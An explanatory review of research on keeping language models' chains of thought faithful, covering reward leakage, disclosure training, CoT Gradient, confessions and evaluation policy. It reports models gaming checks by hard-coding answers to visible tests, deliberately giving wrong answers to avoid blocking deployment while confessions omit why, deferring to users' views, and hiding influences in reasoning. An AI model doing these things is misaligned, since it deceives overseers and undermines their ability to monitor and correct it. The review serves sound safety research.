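Laboratories that prohibit grading the chain of thought need to check that they are following the rule. OpenAI found its own errors with an automatic detector, and Redwood Research thinks it plausible that the detector will reliably prevent OpenAI from repeating them. A laboratory could test such a detector by deliberately leaking the chain of thought to the grader in a small training run and counting how many of the leaks it catches.

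The same review warns against concentrating too much on accidental grading, because other influences on the chain of thought may matter more. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model can inherit reasoning that earlier training had already made less candid. Rewards on the answer can also leak into the reasoning, as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* argued. In the basic form of reinforcement learning for language models, each response pushes the model's parameters in the direction

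r(x, y) × [∇ log π(c|x) + ∇ log π(y|x, c)].

Here c is the chain of thought, y is now only the answer, and ∇ log π is the change that would make a piece of text more likely. The reward r depends only on the answer, but it multiplies both terms. Suppose when a model writes "the user wants to hear yes" in its chain of thought, it usually admits this in its answer, and users dislike the admission. The low score then makes the thought less likely too, even though no user has read it.

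Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found that reasoning can become less faithful even when training does not penalise its content. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary maths problems without hints, rewarding correct answers, and tested it at intervals on problems with a wrong hint. As training went on, responses that followed the hint disclosed it less and less often. Xiong and colleagues saw the opposite in the early training of two small models, but found that such gains depended on the training data and its difficulty. Keeping graders away from the chain of thought therefore removes one source of pressure but does not guarantee faithful reasoning.

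A laboratory can go further and have a separate model write the text that users see. Users' approval then trains only the writing model, while the reasoning model is rewarded for correct results. This keeps approval from influencing the reasoning model, as long as that model's reward never includes users' ratings of the text. Laboratories that show summaries already run a second model, so the extra cost is modest.

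All the pressure to please then falls on the model that writes the summaries, which are the only text most customers read. These summaries need to be tested separately for faithfulness, even if the chain of thought is faithful. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes one displayed summary that covered only the closing remarks about how to format the answer and contained none of the mathematics.

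To test whether its summaries of chains of thought are faithful, a laboratory could summarize two sets of chains, one in which the model acknowledges a cue and one in which it doesn't. It would then count how many acknowledgments the summaries omit and how many they invent. Both counts are necessary, because a summarizer that mentioned the cue every time would omit no acknowledgments but would invent many. No laboratory appears to have published such a test of its summaries.

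### Rewarding disclosure

Hiding the reasoning from graders removes a penalty for candour but adds no reward for it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded post-hoc explanations for mentioning an influence that had changed the answer and for omitting one that had not.

In one of their illustrations, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. Adding the word "secretly" might change the answer to taking credit, and a faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy. Training works as follows:

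1. Ask the question with and without the inserted text, and record whether the answer changed.
2. Give the model the altered question and its own answer, and have it write 16 explanations.
3. Check whether each explanation mentions the inserted text.
4. Give a reward of 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise.

The insertion changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would average only 0.5.

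The main score is the correlation between influence and mention. Let h be the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, f the share of the others that they mention, and m the average of h and f. With balanced examples, the correlation is

(h − f) / (2√(m(1 − m))).

A model that mentioned 77% of the insertions that mattered and 23% of those that didn't would score 0.54. Scores were near zero before training and rose to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B after training on random words. For statements of opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, the paper reports scores of 0.664 and 0.607.

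Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, but their explanations still did not mention the insertion. So a model can have usable information about what influenced it without disclosing it. The results for random words are safer to rely on, because the paper reports exactly the same two figures for opinions on this yes-or-no task, which may be a copying error.

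The skill carried over well to new sets of questions but poorly to new kinds of influence. After training only on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on opinions, roughly what it would get by mentioning 59% of the opinions that mattered and 41% of those that didn't. Qwen showed no comparable transfer, and in neither model did the skill transfer from opinions to random words. Poor transfer is the method's most important limit, because a laboratory can't insert every influence that a model will encounter in use.

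The study has other limitations. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions influenced the model's decisions, but they did not update the record as the model changed. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model's decisions changing to match the old record. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they mentioned no insertion, which avoids false mentions but gives the reader less information. The study did not measure the effect on accuracy or ask people what they thought of the new explanations.

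In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used larger models and trained the chain of thought itself. A second model reads a chain of thought written when a cue was present and predicts what the first model's answer would have been without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and training favours the rewritten version over the original.

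In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a donut their husband had saved for the morning, and added that they thought it wasn't. GPT-OSS-120B answered "no" both before and after training. Before training, it noted the user's view but defended the answer on its merits, calling the matter minor. After training, it wrote that people would normally judge the act unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response "to align with your perspective". The method rewards disclosure, but the model can still defer to the user.

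On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the reader detected 87% of the answers influenced by a cue, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Task accuracy usually fell by one or two points. Simply instructing a model to be faithful helped much less, even when the prompt described the test.

Training carried over to new cues better in Hase and Potts's experiment than in Cheah and colleagues', but only when the new cues were similar to the training cues. Hase and Potts scored each model by multiplying the share of influenced answers that the reader detected by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared, then taking the square root. On six cues kept out of training, a large Qwen model's score rose from 35% to 70%. All the training cues favored an option. On cues that counted against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from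 53% to 57%. Training on cues also did not help readers predict the model's answers to related questions that contained no cue. Training directly on prediction raised accuracy by about two points.

### Ranking explanations by a faithfulness test

Preference training can use a faithfulness test instead of human raters. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write several chains of thought for each question and scored each one with such a test. Training then favoured the highest-scoring chain over the lowest.

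Four of the tests alter the chain of thought and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. They cut the text short, insert a mistake into it, replace it with meaningless filler, or paraphrase it. In the first three, the chain of thought counts as faithful if confidence falls a lot, because that suggests the answer depended on the text. Paraphrasing a faithful chain of thought should not change the model's confidence. Another test removes the knowledge behind one step from the model and checks whether the answer changes.

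These are some of the scores for Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions:

| Test used in training | Cut short | Mistake | Filler | Paraphrase (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |

Training on inserted mistakes doubled the score on the inserted-mistake test, barely changed the result for cutting the reasoning short, and made the paraphrase result worse. A laboratory that reported only the inserted-mistake test would announce a large gain in faithfulness. Training on filler produced a smaller gain on its own test but improved the results on all four tests.

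Across three small models and two sets of questions, training on one of the four text-altering tests raised scores on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on the forgetting test raised scores more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons, which covered the four text-altering tests and another that checks whether the same words in the question influenced both the reasoning and the answer. Average gains were small, at about 0.02. Accuracy rose by six to eight points on the science questions and hardly changed on logic puzzles, so the method did not make the models less capable.

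The best-documented change is closer agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer. Asked for a good way to improve health, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip but wrote that its main benefit was often aesthetic. After training, the model wrote that a spa trip implies rest, which is good for health. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the shared gains on the text-altering tests to this kind of improvement. But agreement also makes an explanation plausible, and a human rater would have preferred the second version too. The tests may therefore be rewarding text that better supports the answer, even if it doesn't report the answer's causes more accurately.

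Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes this study. Sun treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities and argues that no single measure is enough for every task.

### Making the answer depend on the written reasoning

Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. They reason that a prompt can affect an answer through the chain of thought or by a direct route that bypasses it, and that ordinary training strengthens whichever route earns reward. Their most successful method, CoT Gradient, computes the model's outputs as usual but lets only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to parameter updates.

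The researchers tested CoT Gradient and three related methods on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With standard training, a small Google model learned to follow the guess but seldom mentioned it. With these methods, it mentioned the guess far more often. The researchers also changed the guess in either the prompt or the chain of thought to see which change affected the answer more. With standard training, changing the prompt came to have the larger effect. CoT Gradient and two of the related methods largely prevented this, which suggests that they did more than make the model mention the guess.

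In another task, models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing a set of visible tests. Every model learned to write a table of the expected answers instead of fixing the program. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After standard training, the models wrote about things like empty lists in their chain of thought and almost never revealed the table. After CoT Gradient, they usually revealed it.

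CoT Gradient reversed the trend in the maths model that had become less candid about hints. About 90% of the chains of thought that followed a hint contained it, although the model had seen no hints in training. Accuracy without hints was as good as before. This is better evidence of transfer than Cheah and colleagues obtained, because the method did not depend on any particular influence. But a chain of thought can contain the hint's number without any acknowledgment that the hint decided the answer. Such explicit acknowledgment only held steady instead of declining.

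CoT Gradient makes misconduct easier to see, but the models still cheated on the programs and followed wrong hints. Two of the other methods need so much computation that the researchers could not use them on the 7-billion-parameter maths model. The largest model they trained with these methods had 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the approach would work on a commercial model.

### Learning the test instead of the property

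All of these methods optimise a measurable proxy for faithfulness, so a model may score better without becoming more faithful. A planted cue, such as a professor's opinion inserted into the prompt, is easy to recognise. A model could learn to mention anything that looks planted, which would raise its score on cue tests without making it any more likely to mention the ordinary wording that shaped its answer. Rewards that also penalise false mentions make this harder, but it could still happen if planted cues usually affect the answer and planted noise looks different from them.

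Some measures of faithfulness are misleading even before anyone trains models to score well on them. Jia and colleagues compared a Qwen model that acknowledged hints in 89.4% of the relevant cases with a DeepSeek model that did so in 54.3%. One of their measures, which checks how much the answer changes when the chain of thought is removed, ranked the DeepSeek model as more faithful.

Training or instructing a model to avoid the visible signs of a fault can also make the fault worse. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studied models that are given an answer and write reasoning to reach it. Suppressing mention of the answer reduced the overlap in wording, so the reasoning would have looked more independent to a reader, but it depended more on the answer than before.

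Successful monitoring does not prove that a model's reasoning is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a case in which a monitor detected the influence of an authority's hint, although nobody had verified that the reasoning was faithful. In a task about security flaws, there was evidence that the reasoning affected the result, but a monitor with full information about the task still failed. A laboratory that trains for either faithfulness or monitorability has to test the other separately.

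The best protection is to hold back an entire kind of influence from training and use it only for testing. Cheah and colleagues' figure of 0.178 and Hase and Potts's four-point gain on cues against an option matter more than the high scores on familiar cues. Laboratories also must not use the held-back test to decide which model to keep, or selection will slowly turn it into another training target.

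Hase and Potts's method also breaks the rule against grading the chain of thought, because it trains on a model's assessment of the reasoning. Their reward favours disclosure, unlike Google's penalty, but it still teaches a model to write for a reader. If a laboratory adopted the method, its model's chain of thought would disclose more about known cues, but the laboratory could be less sure that training pressure hadn't shaped the rest of the text. Cheah and colleagues avoid this conflict by training a separate explanation that the model writes after its answer.

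### Confessions

OpenAI has tried a similar separation when training models to report misconduct. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a model completes a task and then reports whether it followed its instructions. A judge scores the report only for honesty, and the model keeps any reward it earned for the task, even if the report admits to cheating.

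The exam example shows why this might work. Silent use of the hint earned 0.94, and admitting it on the exam paper cost half a point. Suppose instead that a separate report earns k points when the judge accepts it as honest. The judge accepts a true admission with probability a and a false denial with probability b. A model that used the hint then expects

0.94 + ak if it admits this, and 0.94 + bk if it denies it.

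The exam score is the same whether the model admits or denies cheating, so admitting it is better whenever a is greater than b. The judge can accept many false denials as long as it accepts true admissions more often. Barak and colleagues expect this because a model that cheated can point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for unknown ones.

They tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. One prompt asked for a letter from a chef whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its first sentence "(12)", although it had 11 words. As the model learned tricks like this, the judge became worse at noticing when answers broke the rules. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In its confession about the chef's letter, the model reported that it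 had not met the word limits.

In a later training run, OpenAI checked confessions on several kinds of bad behaviour that the training had not covered. Training made models much more likely to report the behaviour as a failure to meet an objective when it had occurred. It had little effect on false confessions because these were already rare.

One result got worse, and it directly concerns faithfulness. In a test where a high score would supposedly stop a model's deployment, some models gave wrong answers on purpose. Their confessions often accurately reported the wrong answers but did not explain that the models gave them to avoid a high score.

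Confessions also did poorly at revealing influences such as hints and biases. In many of these tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though adding the confession sometimes helped. Barak and colleagues say the comparison is preliminary and that these tests are a poor fit for confessions, because following a hint is not necessarily wrongdoing. Still, this comparison matters most for explanations. The researchers also found that models failed to confess more often when they had been confused than when they had broken the rules on purpose, and a model may not recognise a small bias at all.

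The argument for honesty weakens as models get better at predicting what a judge will believe. If a model can predict that the judge will accept "nothing went wrong", or an admission of a trivial fault, then *b* may be as high as *a*. The word-counting experiment does not test this, because the model's faults were easy to verify once it had pointed them out.

OpenAI can add confessions to its ordinary training tasks instead of building special tests, because the judge doesn't need the right answer. Confessions also work for models that write no chain of thought. The main drawbacks are that they require extra text and time for judging, and that they come after the fact, so they can't prevent the faults they report.

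### What raters and product teams measure

Laboratories could also change the approval signal. Ferreira and colleagues did this by giving the reward model evidence of whether the cue had changed the answer. This reduced unfaithful explanations most on tasks with no correct answer to reward. Laboratories could show human raters similar evidence, but someone would still have to decide which influences to test.

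A product team could replace some satisfaction ratings with a prediction task, in which users read an explanation and predict how the model will answer a related question. This takes longer than pressing a thumbs-up button and may not help much, since explanations barely improved people's predictions of GPT-4 in the earlier experiments. Two-sided explanations are easier to add to a product, but they address overreliance more than faithfulness. They made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and the second side may be no more faithful than the first.

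Release decisions may be the easiest place to start. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. A similar rule for explanations could require a new model's acknowledgment rate to be at least as high as its predecessor's, whatever its approval scores.

Such a test would cost little compared with training a model. If a cue changes 20% of answers, 2,000 questions yield about 400 usable cases. With 400 cases per model, the difference between two models' rates has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points when both rates are near 50%. A comparison that precise can detect a large decline but not a slow one over many releases, so the laboratory should also compare each new model with a fixed early one. No published evidence shows whether any company would delay a popular model for failing such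 a test.

### Published policies and reports

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, a document it uses in training Claude, says that Claude's reasoning may be exploratory but should reflect the true reasoning behind Claude's behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, says that models should not mislead users, including by deliberately withholding information that matters. The Spec treats the chain of thought as hidden, partly because it can contain material not allowed in an answer, though users may see a summary.

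These policies give outsiders a standard to hold the companies to, but they don't show that the models meet it. A grader that checks compliance by reading the text has the same difficulty as any other rater.

Measurements are more useful. In August 2025, AEI, an American think tank, noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and a separate group of researchers had both recommended that laboratories measure and report how well people can read a model's reasoning. Companies have since published unflattering results, including Anthropic's admission that it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning is complete, and Google's account of its small training run.

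OpenAI has also released most of the datasets behind its monitorability score, along with the code to compute it and a way to make the estimates less sensitive to random changes in answers (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Outsiders can now run these tests on any model whose chain of thought they can read, which excludes commercial models that return only summaries. For those models, the public still depends on what the companies choose to report, or on outside reviewers such as Redwood Research.

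### The measures compared

| Measure | Pressure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping graders from the chain of thought | Direct reward for reasoning that looks good | Fairly strong, from Google's two runs, but rewards on answers still leak through |
| Automatic detection of accidental grading | Errors that break that rule | Moderate: it found real cases at OpenAI, but its miss rate is unknown |
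| A separate model for user-facing text | User approval reaching the reasoning | Mostly theoretical, with no published fidelity test of summaries |
| Rewarding disclosure of influences | Lack of any reward for candour | Strong for familiar cues, weak for new kinds of influence |
| Ranking by a faithfulness test | Preference for plausible text | Weak: small gains that often fail to carry over to other tests |
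| CoT Gradient | Learning to bypass the written reasoning | Moderate, on three tasks with models of up to 12 billion parameters |
| Confessions | Loss of reward for admitting misconduct | Moderate for misconduct, weak for hints and biases |
| Telling the judge what changed the answer | The judge's inability to see the process | Moderate, in two small models and for known cues only |
| Prediction tasks and two-sided explanations | Ratings based on satisfaction | Weak for faithfulness, with some evidence that two-sided explanations reduce acceptance |
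| Launch criteria that override approval | Release decisions based on popularity | Untested for explanations |
| Published policies and test results | Commercial reasons to keep quiet about unfaithfulness | Indirect: companies have disclosed bad results, but nobody has measured the effect on models |
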